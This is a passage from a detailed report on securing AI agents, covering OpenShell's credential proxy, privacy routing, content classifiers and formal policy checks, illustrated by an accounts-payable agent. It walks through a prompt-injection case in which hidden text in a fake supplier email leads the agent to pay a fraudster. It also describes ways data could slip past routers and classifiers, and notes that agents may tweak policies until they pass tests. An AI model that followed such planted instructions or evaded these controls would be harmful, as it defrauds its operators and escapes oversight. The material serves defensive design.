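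NVIDIA's *Providers* describes how this works in OpenShell. The operator stores the payment key with the gateway. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable where a program would normally find the key contains a meaningless token. The program puts this token in its request, exactly as it would with a real key. The proxy then makes two separate checks:

1. The network policy must allow this program to contact this destination.
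2. The operator or the service's profile must have tied the key to this host, port and path.

If both checks pass, the proxy swaps in the real key and forwards the request. If the agent sends its GitHub placeholder to another host on the allowed list, the second check fails. The proxy then refuses the request and records a security finding without including the secret. It also refuses requests with expired or unknown placeholders.

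Docker's sandboxes follow the same pattern, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. So does OpenClaw, whose documentation warns that such a proxy does not replace process and network isolation. An agent that broke out of its sandbox and into the proxy could still read the real key.

Some tools cannot work with a placeholder. Slack's software checks that a token starts with the expected letters before it sends anything, so it rejects OpenShell's placeholder. Other programs use the key to calculate a signature and never send the key itself, so the proxy has nothing to replace. *feat(provider): selective credential passthrough*, a proposal by project contributor laitingsheng, would let operators put the real key into the agent's environment in such cases. It was still open in May 2026. OpenShell can now itself sign requests to Amazon's cloud, which removes one reason for the exception. Docker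 already has an opt-out for some logins and acknowledges that it weakens the isolation. A buyer who hears that agents "never see real credentials" could ask for a list of the exceptions in its own deployment.

Services can also expose keys in their responses. OpenShell's proxy does not alter responses, so the agent can read a key that a service repeats in an error message or displays on a settings page. Zuplo's *Upstream Credentials* describes an optional gateway filter that masks secrets in responses before the agent receives them.

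### How OpenShell's handling of keys changed

NVIDIA has promised since OpenShell's first week that agents would not handle real keys, but its early documentation did not clearly support the promise. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026), dated 18 March, says that agent code never receives the real values, but also that the agent "receives the credentials as environment variables during provisioning". The version of NVIDIA's *Manage Providers and Credentials* from about 20 March says that the sandbox receives all credentials from every attached provider (OpenShell's term for a stored set of keys for one service). It lists the environment variables and does not mention placeholders. The project's early introduction promised only that keys would stay out of the sandbox's files.

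Most readers would take this to mean that the real keys were inside the sandbox, but it could also mean that the variables held placeholders. The change log in ellamind's copy suggests that the proxy was already substituting some keys, though it doesn't show which version introduced substitution. Version 0.0.15 made the proxy decrypt all TLS traffic automatically so that it could inject credentials, whereas before that the operator had to request decryption in the policy. A company that ran OpenShell in March therefore can't tell from these documents whether its agents could read the keys, and would be wise to replace any it used then.

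Around 1 April, a revised edition of NVIDIA's *Manage Providers and Credentials* explicitly described placeholders for credentials. The proxy replaced them with the real values in headers and web addresses, but not in request bodies. If the proxy had not decrypted the connection, the placeholder was sent unchanged. The service would have rejected the request, but the key would not have leaked.

A more serious gap remained in May, when *Providers v2* still listed restricting each key to its own service as a future plan. Without that restriction, a network rule for one host did not stop the proxy from inserting another service's key into a request to that host. An agent under an attacker's influence could have sent the payment placeholder to any allowed host whose incoming requests the attacker could read, and the proxy would have filled in the real key. This theft would not have broken NVIDIA's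 promise, because the agent would never have seen the key.

By September, NVIDIA's documentation described the second check, which closes this gap. In October, NVIDIA said the supervisor, which controls access to credentials, runs completely separately from the sandbox. The gateway stores the keys. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, version 0.1.6, released on 27 October, stops it from starting unless the operator has set up authentication. The index lists no change to credential injection in that release or in version 0.1.7 a week later, and it has not tested the product.

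The design is now much stronger than it was in the spring. A buyer still needs to know which version a supplier's product uses, because the supplier could make the same marketing claim about a product based on May's code, which lacks the second check.

### Tokens that expire and records of who acted

A stolen key does less damage if it soon stops working. OpenShell's gateway can keep a long-term secret private and use it to obtain short-lived access tokens, which the proxy inserts into requests. A sample profile in NVIDIA's documentation renews the token five minutes before it expires and limits its life to one hour, so a stolen token would work for no longer than that. The short life does not restrain an agent that is following an attacker's instructions, because the gateway keeps renewing the token while the agent is working.

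A token's scope, meaning the operations the service will accept from its holder, limits what the agent can do. If the payment service issues a token that can only create payments, the agent cannot use it to add users or download account statements. The service enforces the scope itself, so the limit holds even if an attacker gets around the proxy. Proxy rules can be more specific than the scopes a service offers, so it makes sense to use both. However, the operator has to check the scope, because as of May, OpenShell did not look up what a token allowed. A careless operator could attach an administrator's token and rely entirely on the network rules.

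It also matters whose authority the agent uses. If it logs in as Priya, a finance clerk, the payment service logs the agent's payments as if she had made them herself. Delegated identity records both the person and the agent. According to Biometric Update, IBM's Agent Identity, which works with OpenShell, can name the person as the subject and the agent as the actor in the audit record. HashiCorp Vault, which stores and issues secrets, supplies the short-lived credentials and can restrict which systems they open.

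OpenShell can store a user's login token in the gateway and exchange it for a token that a particular service accepts, without putting the login token in the sandbox.

With such a record, an investigator could find every payment the agent made for Priya, and the company could cut off the agent without locking her out. A service that checks both identities could also block the agent from doing anything Priya isn't allowed to do herself. But if Priya is allowed to pay suppliers, a fraudulent payment by her agent is within her authority, and the log will show it as properly delegated.

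### A changed payee and a key that nobody stole

Suppose the finance department has done all of this. The payment key stays in the gateway, the token lasts an hour and can only create payments, and the proxy allows four hosts. A fraudster emails the invoice mailbox in the name of Hartley Paper, a real supplier. The email has a genuine-looking invoice for $4,800 and a note that Hartley has changed banks. In hidden text, the fraudster also tells the agent that staff have already confirmed the new account.

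The model accepts the note. The agent's payment tool sends a POST request to the payment service with the fraudster's account number in the body and the placeholder in the header. The proxy's rules allow this program to contact this host with this method and path, and the key belongs to this service, so the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request. The key is valid and has the right scope, so the payment service sends the money.

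No control malfunctioned, and the fraudster still does not have the key. Hiding a key prevents someone from using it elsewhere, but the agent can still use the access it grants wherever the policy permits. Zuplo, which sells this kind of gateway, writes in its documentation that keeping the key from a caller "does not change what a caller with legitimate access can do", and that deciding whether a call should happen is a separate job.

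That job requires rules about the payment itself. The most direct rule limits payments to a list of approved accounts. The payment service refuses any other account, and only staff can edit the list, using a credential that the agent cannot use. The fraudulent payment to "Hartley" then fails even if the model classifies it as legitimate. The list also delays payment of the first invoice from every new supplier, and of invoices after a genuine change of bank, until someone adds the account. It does not help if a fraudster persuades a member of staff to add an account, or if a dishonest supplier already on the list sends an inflated bill.

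Limits on payment amounts reduce losses but don't prevent them. A cap of $5,000 per payment would let the $4,800 invoice through, and a fraudster who knew the cap could send several. A limit on the daily total works better. If the agent can pay out no more than $20,000 a day and the company discovers the fraud after 20 working days, it can lose at most $400,000. But a daily limit could also leave honest suppliers unpaid at the end of a busy month, and invoices above the per-payment cap have to wait for a person to handle them.

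The department could also require a second approval, with the payment service holding a payment until an employee releases it. This can stop all the frauds described here, but only if the employee checks the account details against something other than the email, for example by calling Hartley on the number already on file. If the approval screen displays the agent's own summary, the employee would be reading the fraudster's claims again. Reviewing every payment would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, and clerks who approve hundreds of routine payments tend to stop checking them. The company could require approval only when the payee is new or the amount is unusual, so ordinary invoices go through without delay.

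OpenShell's network rules are not well suited to these checks. The rules that NVIDIA documented in May for ordinary web services match the method, path and URL parameters, but the payee and amount would normally be in the request body. The payment service can enforce the checks if it has the necessary settings. OpenShell can still help protect the list of payees. If the list is in the supplier records, a rule that gives the agent read-only access to those records stops it from adding the fraudster's account and then paying it.

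If the payment service has no such settings, the company can put a small tool in front of it. Anthropic recommends tools that run outside the sandbox and make the authenticated request themselves. A payment tool could accept only an invoice number from the agent, then look up the approved account and the amount on the purchase order, so the agent could not supply a bank account. Someone has to write and maintain the tool, and a clerk would have to handle any invoice that differs from its purchase order, perhaps because of a delivery charge.

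### Why an allowed service is part of the boundary

A sandbox restricts the agent's own connections but not what an allowed service does at the agent's request, and that service may have much wider access than the sandbox. When an agent holds broad credentials for an allowed domain, Anthropic advises operators to make sure the agent cannot use that domain to trigger other network requests or send data out.

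On GitHub, for example, an agent that can write to a code repository may be able to add a file that tells GitHub's build service to run a script. The script runs on GitHub's machines, with whatever network access and stored secrets the build service gives it. OpenShell's proxy would process only a permitted write to a permitted host. As documented in May, OpenShell's built-in GitHub profile allows both reading and writing through GitHub's API. If the operator has turned on rules from such profiles, attaching GitHub credentials to a sandbox adds that access to the operator's own policy. To limit the agent to reading code, the operator would need a custom profile or a read-only token.

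The accounts-payable agent has similar openings. The records service might have a function that emails a report to any address, and the payment service might send a notice of each transaction to a web address that the customer can change. In either case, the agent makes a request to an allowed host, and the service sends the data to the attacker from its own servers. The operator can block these functions by path or use a token whose scope excludes them, but first has to find them by reviewing each service's functions, and has to repeat the review whenever the service adds new ones. A policy that allows only specific methods and paths blocks a new function by default if it has its own path, whereas a policy that allows the whole host lets the agent use it immediately.

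## Privacy routing and what reaches an outside model

The model provider is an allowed service too, and it probably receives more of the company's data than any other. After the accounts-payable agent looks up Hartley Paper's bank details, every later model call sends them to the provider again until the task ends or the harness trims the message list. Vendors offer privacy routing to control this, but they use the term for three designs with very different guarantees.

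### Destination, content and rewriting

Destination routing sends every model call to a backend that the operator has chosen. If that backend is a model on the company's own server, no model call carries bank details or other sensitive data outside the company, whatever the agent puts in it. This guarantee doesn't depend on software recognising sensitive text. If an outside provider runs the backend, the provider receives the full content of every call.

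With content routing, a classifier checks each request to choose between a local and an outside model. Red Hat's *Intelligent inference request routing for large language models* describes a router that checks for personal data as well as choosing a suitable model. Intel's *Release Notes* describe a router that can run a small classifier on the user's last message and use the result to pick a local or cloud model. Classifying only that message suits a chatbot better than an agent. The last user message to the accounts-payable agent may be "process today's invoices", while the bank details are in a tool result elsewhere in the message list. The classifier never processes tool results unless the harness presents them as user messages, as some do.

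Rewriting removes or replaces private details before the outside model receives the request. The simplest rewriters search for patterns. Traefik's Content Guard, a filter for web gateways, can use fixed patterns or Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognises items such as email addresses and phone numbers. A local language model can rephrase the whole request.

A rewriter might replace "Hartley Paper" with "Supplier A" and each bank account with a numbered placeholder. It would keep a private table of the real values and restore them in the reply. If the same account always gets the same placeholder, the outside model can tell that the account on the invoice differs from the one on file, but not that the only difference is a pair of swapped digits, which would suggest a typing error rather than fraud. The more the rewriter hides, the fewer judgements of this kind the outside model can make.

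### What OpenShell's privacy router does

OpenShell's privacy router controls where model calls go but doesn't examine prompts for sensitive content. According to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* (May 2026 edition), each sandbox has a special address, inference.local, where the agent sends its model calls. The router removes any key the agent supplied and all but a few approved headers. It then replaces the model name with the operator's choice, adds the real key and forwards the request. In NVIDIA's sample program, the agent asks for a model called "anything" with the key "unused", and the call works because the router discards both. NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, from launch week in March, gives the same outline.

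Each gateway uses one provider and one model for all its sandboxes. A company that wants its payroll agent to use a local model and its marketing agent to use an outside one must therefore either run two gateways or let one agent contact its provider directly under the ordinary network rules.

Despite its name, the inference.local address can lead to a model hosted anywhere. The backend can be Anthropic, NVIDIA or any service compatible with OpenAI's interface, and the June edition of NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* adds Google's Vertex AI. The NVIDIA engineer pimlock explains in *Improvements to inference routing* that the address was originally for a local model and the project added outside models for operators who could not run their own, for example because they had no GPU.

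An operator can also change where prompts are sent while agents are working. NVIDIA (2026) advertises a single command that switches an agent from a model on the company's hardware to NVIDIA's cloud without a restart. Running sandboxes pick up such a change within about five seconds. Prompts that would have stayed inside the company can then leave it, and the agent's requests look the same as before. A buyer who relies on local routing should ask who can run that command and whether anyone is alerted when they do.

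The sample NemoClaw installation in NVIDIA (2026) uses a model hosted by NVIDIA, so a user who copies it sends prompts to NVIDIA. NemoClaw also has an experimental router that reads each query, but its purpose is to save money. A small model predicts which models in a pool can answer correctly, and the router picks the cheapest one whose predicted accuracy is within 20 percentage points of the best. Both models in the sample pool run on NVIDIA's servers, so a query containing a supplier's records would leave the company whichever model the router picked.

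### NVIDIA's claims in March

In a GitHub issue that was online in June, OpenShell's developers wrote that the privacy router "is not privacy-aware" and that it takes the first route with a matching protocol. In the routing discussion, pimlock listed content-based routing as a future capability. NVIDIA's descriptions would lead most readers to think that the router can already recognise sensitive context. At the March launch, NVIDIA said the router keeps such context on the device with local models and uses outside models "only when policy allows". In April, NVIDIA's architecture page still called the router "privacy-aware", although the request flow on the same page had no step that checked content.

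The launch claim can still hold if the operator chooses a local model, because all context, sensitive or not, then stays on the company's hardware. NVIDIA's overview of OpenShell more accurately describes privacy routing and network policies as controlling where model traffic can go.

Two days after the launch, NVIDIA made the broader claim that OpenShell ensures no agent data leaves the corporate network (*What is the best way to ensure no AI agent data leaves*, 2026). This holds if a company blocks network access, runs the model on internal hardware and allows no outside addresses, which rules out the accounts-payable agent. The page ends with the much weaker claim that no *unauthorised* transfer can occur, since the operator decides what to authorise. On a related page, NVIDIA adds the condition that the operator has configured a local backend, and calls keeping context local a "design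 goal".

So NVIDIA described a possible configuration as if it were a property of the product. A buyer can quickly check the configuration by looking up the gateway's current provider and the network policy's list of allowed hosts. If that list includes a model provider's own address, an agent could bypass the router. The agent would need a key, which an attacker could supply in a planted email. NVIDIA advises operators to leave those addresses off the list.

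### Content checks that the company supplies

The gap led to a new feature over the summer. In June, pimlock's *RFC 0005* pointed out that OpenShell's control "stops at the destination". The policy could let a sandbox contact OpenAI but could not judge what a request contained. The RFC proposed passing outgoing requests through middleware, a service that can read, change or block them. Its main example, Privacy Guard, replaces an uploaded image with a short notice before the request reaches a cloud model. The proposal was still open for comment in late June, when *rfc-0009* (pimlock, 2026) called it a research preview.

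NVIDIA had documented a working version by July, but its built-in detector is very limited. According to the July edition of NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware*, the detector recognises only tokens that begin with "sk-", a common prefix for access keys, and may not find or fully remove even those. It would let Hartley's bank details through. A company can connect its own detector, such as Presidio or a local language model, but in the July edition it has only half a second to answer by default. A local model rewriting a long message list could easily take longer. The operator can raise the limit to at most 30 seconds.

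The current edition of NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware* says that by December these services could also check responses and outgoing text on WebSockets, which are continuous two-way connections. If the service fails, OpenShell blocks the traffic by default. This is the right default for privacy, but an overloaded detector can then stop the agent from working. The detector also reads everything in plain text, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. Under pimlock's proposal, whoever runs the detector is responsible for its accuracy.

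A buyer needs to check whether the middleware covers calls to inference.local. NVIDIA's description of the feature doesn't mention that address. OpenShell selects middleware after checking the network policy, but in the spring documentation it handled inference.local before that check, so these calls may bypass the middleware. The buyer can find out by pointing the route at a test server that records what it receives, turning on the built-in detector for all hosts and having the agent send a fake "sk-" key in a prompt. If the key arrives intact, the company's content checks don't cover calls to inference.local, which is the traffic it most wants to check.

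A company that supplies its own detector can use OpenShell to rewrite or block requests. But in June, NVIDIA's developers had only an outline of how OpenShell might send sensitive requests to a different model.

### What a 98% detection rate means

Suppose a company adds a content router from another vendor. Its agents make 20,000 model calls a day, and 5% of them, or 1,000, contain sensitive data. The router's classifier detects 98% of these, which go to a local model. The other 20 go to the outside provider each day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days.

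The classifier also mistakes some harmless calls for sensitive ones. If it does this with 3% of the 19,000 harmless calls, it diverts 570 of them to the local model. The local model then handles 1,550 calls a day, more than a third of which didn't need to go there.

Most classifiers give each request a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a request counts as sensitive. The semantic router from vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running models, has a dashboard for adjusting such thresholds. A lower threshold might raise detection to 99.5% and false alarms to 10%. The company would then leak 5 sensitive requests a day and divert 1,900 harmless ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm a leak would do. A company whose worst case is an embarrassing email might accept 20 leaks a day, but a hospital that sends patient records probably could not accept 5.

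The 20 missed requests are hard to find afterwards because they are mixed in with 18,430 harmless ones that the classifier also let through. About one in 920 of the requests sent outside is a miss, so an auditor who read 500 of them would more likely than not find none. To measure the detection rate, the company needs a test set of requests from its own work that it already knows are sensitive.

Agents send the same data repeatedly, so the number of tasks that leak depends on how the classifier's misses are distributed. If each sensitive task involves ten calls that all contain a supplier's bank details, the 1,000 sensitive calls come from 100 tasks. If the misses fell at random, about 18 tasks a day would leak something, since the chance of catching all ten calls is 0.98 to the tenth power, or roughly 82%. If the classifier always made the same decision about the same task, only two tasks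 would leak, but they would leak on every call. Real classifiers fall between these two cases. A router can reduce leaks by keeping a whole task on the local model after the first detection, but a false alarm would then keep the rest of that task there too.

None of these figures apply when an attacker is trying to evade the classifier. A planted instruction could make the agent encode account numbers or spell them out in words, and a classifier that detects 98% of ordinary bank details might then detect very few. Destination routing to a local model doesn't have this weakness, because the router doesn't read the text to decide where to send it.

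### Research on redaction and divided work

Researchers have tried to get the quality of an outside model without showing it private details. PAPILLON, an early system that Siyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, used a small local model to rewrite the prompt to leave out the private details. The outside model answered the new prompt, and the local model combined that answer with the original request. On real conversations between users and chatbots, the system kept response quality high for 85.5% of queries, but 7.5% of the private details still reached the outside model. Local and outside models have both improved a great deal since, so these figures are best read as early results.

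In *Minions* (2025), Narayan, Biderman and colleagues divided the work differently. Their local model kept a long document, such as a financial report, and an outside model directed the reading. When the two models exchanged messages in an open chat, they achieved 87% of the outside model's performance when working alone. When the outside model broke the job into small questions about short passages, the figure rose to 97.9%. The team wanted to save money and did not measure leakage. The design would still suit the accounts-payable agent. An outside model could request a check of whether the account on the invoice matches the one on file, and a local model could return "no" without revealing either number. This protection holds only if the local model's answers stay that brief, and an outside model that requested the full text might get it.

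Removing names doesn't make text anonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to match online accounts that belonged to the same person. One test linked posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles after the team had removed direct identifiers. The models extracted clues about each author, searched for candidates and compared the most likely ones. At their best, they found 68% of the true matches while 90% of the matches they proposed were correct, whereas older methods found almost no true matches.

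Those writers had said a lot about themselves, and a single redacted invoice reveals much less. But a model provider receives thousands of prompts from the same customer. Replacing a company's name with "Supplier A" does little to hide its identity if the prompts also mention recycled card, a mill in a particular town and a delivery every Tuesday. Redaction works well for data that is dangerous in itself, such as an account number or an access key, but it is much less effective at hiding who a text is about.

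### The price of a weaker model

A fully local model avoids these problems, but the company gives up some quality. Business Standard's *AI agents are changing how companies choose which AI model* (August 2026) reports that smaller models fail more often, make invalid tool calls and may need several rounds of correction when they write code. This repeated work can make a cheap model cost more overall. NVIDIA says its routing software, NeMo Switchyard, matched the accuracy of the best models for about a third of what Claude Opus 4.8 would cost alone. That figure comes from NVIDIA's internal tests of a mixture of models, so it doesn't show how well a company would do with only local ones.

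In the earlier example, suppose the outside model gets 4% of calls wrong and the local model 10%. Content routing sends 1,550 calls a day to the local model, which causes 93 extra errors, and leaks 20 sensitive requests. Sending all 20,000 calls to the local model leaks nothing through model calls but causes 1,200 extra errors. For an agent that pays bills, some of those errors would be wrong payments. A smaller model may also be more likely to follow a planted instruction, in which case protecting suppliers' privacy this way would make fraud more likely. The difference in error rates varies widely by task, and a company can measure it by running a few hundred of its own past invoices through both models.

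### Retention terms

Some companies will let data go to an outside provider under certain conditions, most commonly contractual ones. Providers offer business customers terms that forbid training on their data and limit how long the provider keeps it. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept requests to its developer service for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and offered approved customers the option of having none kept.

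Security specialists sometimes undervalue these contract terms. The terms don't reduce output quality, they cover every request whether or not a classifier would flag it, and they give the company a legal claim if the provider breaks them. A provider with thousands of business customers also has a strong reason to honor them. For supplier invoices, a good contract may well be enough.

A contract can't prevent a breach while the provider is processing the data, and the customer can rarely check that the provider has deleted it. Courts can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored logs of theirs to preserve. It is therefore safer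 to ask a provider not to store data at all than to rely on a promise to delete it later.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to replace part of that trust with hardware. The model runs in a protected area of the server's processor and GPU, and the hardware prevents the machine's owner from reading the data there. Before sending a prompt, the company's software requests an attestation report, which identifies the hardware and the exact software running on it and is signed with a key built into the chip. If the report matches the values it expects, the company's software sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the protected area can decrypt it.

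*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that confidential computing slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. The slowdown was close to zero for large models and long texts, because most of the delay comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. Administration is a bigger drawback than speed, because somebody has to maintain the list of approved software versions and update it with every release. The choice of models is also narrower than on an ordinary cloud service.

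Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the approved program writes prompts to an outside log, they leak even though the hardware protects the program. So the company, or an auditor it trusts, has to examine the code behind the approved values.

In 2025 several academic teams also broke the hardware protection by placing a small device between a server's processor and its memory to read or tamper with the data passing through. The parts cost from about $50 to $1,000. Some of the teams extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, which an attacker could use to produce a valid report for an unprotected machine. The attacks need physical access to the server, which chip makers regard as outside what their products defend against. Confidential computing therefore remains a good defence against a cloud provider's remote administrators and network intruders,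 but a weaker one against a determined person inside the data centre. This matters because many buyers chose it so that they would not have to trust the data centre's owner.

### Other ways out

Even if every prompt goes to a local model, the agent can send out Hartley's bank details through its other tools. Those requests don't pass through the privacy router, so only the network rules and the services themselves restrict them.

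Logs also keep copies of prompts, and a company can easily redact those copies while still sending the original prompt to the model provider. NVIDIA's NeMo Relay, a toolkit for monitoring agents, has filters that change only what it records about a call, according to NVIDIA's *Add Middleware*. The redaction feature in NVIDIA's *PII Redaction Plugin* uses these filters, so an administrator who sees redacted logs might not realize that the provider received the original prompt. A rewriter in the network path can cause the opposite problem, because the harness may have saved the original prompt before the rewriter changed it.

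An agent's memory can carry private data from one route to another. Suppose the agent works with a local model on Monday and saves a note that Hartley has a new account number. On Tuesday the operator switches the gateway to an outside model. The harness loads the note into the message list, which goes to the outside provider. A company that changes routes would need to clear the memory or keep a separate memory for each route.

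Encrypted traffic can also reveal the topic of a conversation. Providers usually stream an answer a few words at a time, and anyone watching the network can see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, used traffic from 28 models to train classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated conversations. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a standard measure of accuracy. In a simulation with one target conversation among 10,000, an observer of many of these models could catch 5% to 50% of the targets with no false alarms. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random padding to their streams, which hides the length of each piece.

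Inferring an agent's topics from its network traffic reveals little about an accounts-payable agent, since people expect it to discuss invoices. The risk is greater for a legal department whose agent has started asking about a merger. Neither redaction nor a zero-retention contract would help, because the observer doesn't need to read the text. Padding the traffic helps, as does having the harness wait for the complete answer instead of streaming it. Running the model on the same premises keeps the traffic off the public internet altogether.

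## What a formal proof about a policy establishes

The proxy, the credential store and the privacy router all apply rules that people have written. Vendors have begun to offer tools that produce mathematical proofs about such rules, such as OpenShell's policy prover.

### How an engine decides one request

Suppose the finance department writes three network rules for the accounts-payable agent:

- Allow the records tool to send GET requests to records.example.com for any path under /suppliers/.
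- Allow the payment tool to send POST requests to payments.example.com at the path /payments.
- Forbid every program from requesting a path that ends in /export.

The engine refuses any request that no rule allows, and a prohibition overrides a permission. When the records tool sends a GET request for /suppliers/4471, only the first rule matches, so the engine allows it. A GET request for /suppliers/export matches both the first rule and the prohibition, so the engine refuses it. A PUT request to change /suppliers/4471 matches no rule, so the engine refuses it too.

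NVIDIA has operators write OpenShell's rules in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. Other products use languages designed for authorisation. One of these is Cedar, which Amazon released in 2023. A Cedar rule can cover the payment itself:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"accounts-payable",
        action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.approved && context.amount <= 5000 };
```

Here the resource is the bank account that would receive the money. The engine allows the payment if the account is marked "approved" and the amount is at most $5,000.

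A policy engine needs other code to intercept the action and collect the facts. HackerNoon's *Authorization Belongs Inside the OpenClaw Agent Loop (Not at the Edge)* demonstrates a harness that holds each tool call, requests a decision from a Cedar service and returns any refusal to the agent with the reason, so the agent can try something else. Amazon's Rex works at a lower level. It runs scripts in a small language with no operating system access of its own, and checks each file or network operation against a Cedar policy before the system call happens, according to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026).

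In either case, the decision is reliable only if the facts it uses are accurate. If the harness took the "approved" mark from the agent's description of the account, an attacker could plant an email that leads the agent to describe an unapproved account as approved, so the mark has to come from the payment service's list.

### Searching for a request that breaks the boundary

A policy with three rules is easy to check by eye, but one with sixty rules is not, especially when an agent has asked to change it twice in one morning. Testing sample requests helps, but it can't cover every possible path because there are infinitely many.

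The alternative is to turn the rules into logic. Let P(r) mean that the new policy allows request r, and let B(r) mean that the boundary allows it. The boundary is a second policy that sets the most access the agent may ever have. The new policy exceeds the boundary if there is any request for which P(r) is true and B(r) is false. A solver such as Z3, which Microsoft Research developed, treats the request's fields as unknowns and searches for values that produce such a request. It works directly on the conditions in the rules, so it doesn't have to try requests one at a time.

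Suppose the boundary lets any program send GET requests to records.example.com on port 443, for paths under /suppliers/. The new policy lets the records tool send GET requests to the same host and port, for paths of the form /suppliers/*number*/bank-details. Every request the new policy allows has that host, port and method, and a path that begins with /suppliers/. The boundary forbids a request only if at least one of those four things is different, so no request can be allowed by the new policy and forbidden by the boundary. The solver therefore finds no solution to the formula, which proves that the new policy is contained in the boundary, even for supplier numbers that don't exist yet.

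Now suppose the agent asks for permission to mark invoices as paid, and a busy operator gives it a preset for reading and writing under /suppliers/. This time the solver finds a solution:

- program: the records tool
- host and port: records.example.com, 443
- method: PUT
- path: /suppliers/4471/bank-details

The counterexample is a request to change Hartley Paper's bank details, which read-only access would have blocked. An operator choosing "read-write" from a menu could easily miss that it allows such a change, but would probably notice it in the counterexample.

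OpenShell's design note *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike* describes using the same query to reject any policy that allows more than a security team's maximum. Z3 searches over the program, host, port, network layer, method and path. In June, OpenShell's developers reported that the approach worked for plain connections, ordinary web requests and WebSockets, though the code was not yet ready to merge. Their prover rejected policies with features it could not model, which is the safe choice. NVIDIA now says the prover accounts for access that service providers contribute, such as permissions that can come with GitHub credentials. NVIDIA limits the claim to "modeled permissions", so a buyer should ask which features of its own policy the model leaves out.

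A formal proof about a policy covers only the query that was run. ShoreGuard's *Policy prover*, a separate tool for OpenShell users, has a ready-made data-theft query that searches for a way to send data to a destination that is not on the approved list. If there is none, the screen shows a green "property holds" banner. That result doesn't rule out uploads to an attacker's account on an approved service.

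### Amazon's precedent

Amazon has used this kind of proof on cloud permissions for years. IAM Access Analyzer works out who can reach a customer's resources, and S3 Block Public Access checks whether a storage bucket is open to the internet (Help Net Security, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, 2026). In 2018, Amazon's researchers described Zelkova, the engine behind such checks, which translates access policies into formulas for a solver. By 2022, Amazon was running a billion solver queries a day.

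This is good evidence that the method works on real policies at scale. However, storage buckets are a favourable case. Almost every company agrees that its private files should not be public, and Amazon runs the service that enforces the policy, so it can keep the model consistent with the service. An agent's policy covers services that other companies run, and what it should allow varies from one business to the next.

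Amazon is now trying the method on agents. Greenlight, which it released as a preview in December 2026, flags conflicting rules and searches for ways an agent could reach resources outside its approved access. It deploys the approved policy to a gateway or sandbox that checks each tool call. In August, Google released a verifier for CEL, a language for access rules, partly because agents have started to write those rules. In an example from Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), an agent tidies up a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production, but it drops the brackets, so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. Digital Magazin's *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* reports Google's concern that an agent may keep adjusting a policy until it passes the existing tests, leaving a policy that fails on inputs nobody tested.

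### Where the account number came from

These queries cover each request in isolation. A legitimate payment to Hartley and a fraudulent one may differ only in the account number, and the fraudulent one is suspicious because its number came from an email. A rule can express that only if the engine has a record of what the agent has read.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a system called FORGE that keeps this record as a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a point in the graph, with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. One of the sample policies amounts to this:

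- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries one.
- Deny any message to an outsider that is tainted and carries a secret.

The first two rules apply repeatedly, so the taint follows the data through any number of steps. Evaluation always finishes and gives a single answer, which is essential because every action must wait for the check.

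Applied to payments, this policy would block every honest payment, because each one also follows a stranger's email and a look-up of bank details. Palumbo and colleagues found the same problem in their tests, where a policy that blocked consequential actions after any contact with untrusted text let the agent complete only a third of its tasks. Their own, more precise policy checks whether the user asked for this kind of action and where each important value came from. It would let the agent pay the account in the supplier records after reading the email, but not the account given in the email.

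FORGE guarantees that an action never happens if the rules derive a denial, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the graph records events and their dependencies correctly. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses FORGE, so a company would still need to sandbox that code.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines a similar check with permissions that expire, an idea that goes back to Hardy's separate token for each file. Its sample banking policy allows one payment, within 30 seconds, for a declared purpose such as paying a bill, and only after the agent has checked the balance. The recipient must also appear in a source the company trusts. If the call passes, the policy engine signs a token for it, and a separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. No call reaches a tool unless it satisfies the policy. To protect Hartley's payments,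 the company would label the bank-details field in its records as trusted and the text of emails as untrusted.

AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refusal. After two refusals, the agent loses its right to make changes, and a third puts it in quarantine. This makes it harder for a hijacked agent to probe for gaps, but under the sample settings a single refusal also stops all payments, because it lowers the score to 0.56 and the payment rule requires at least 0.8. By the paper's recovery formula, the agent would then need 79 normal actions to regain the right to pay. A fraudster whose email provoked one refusal could therefore delay payments to every supplier, even without receiving any money.

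*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. That model receives only the user's request and writes a short program, for example to read each invoice, look up the supplier and pay the amount due. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as emails and fills in values such as the invoice number. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of each value and checks the policy before every tool call. An instruction planted in an email cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads it. It can still make the second model return a false amount, which the policy would have to catch. The design suits invoices, which need the same steps every time, much better than it suits a request like "do what the client asks in this email".

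### Commands whose effects are hard to predict

FORGE, AgentCap and CaMeL all work best when each tool has a known purpose. A coding agent mostly runs shell commands and scripts, and nobody can reliably tell from a command such as "python tidy.py" which files it will read or where it will send them.

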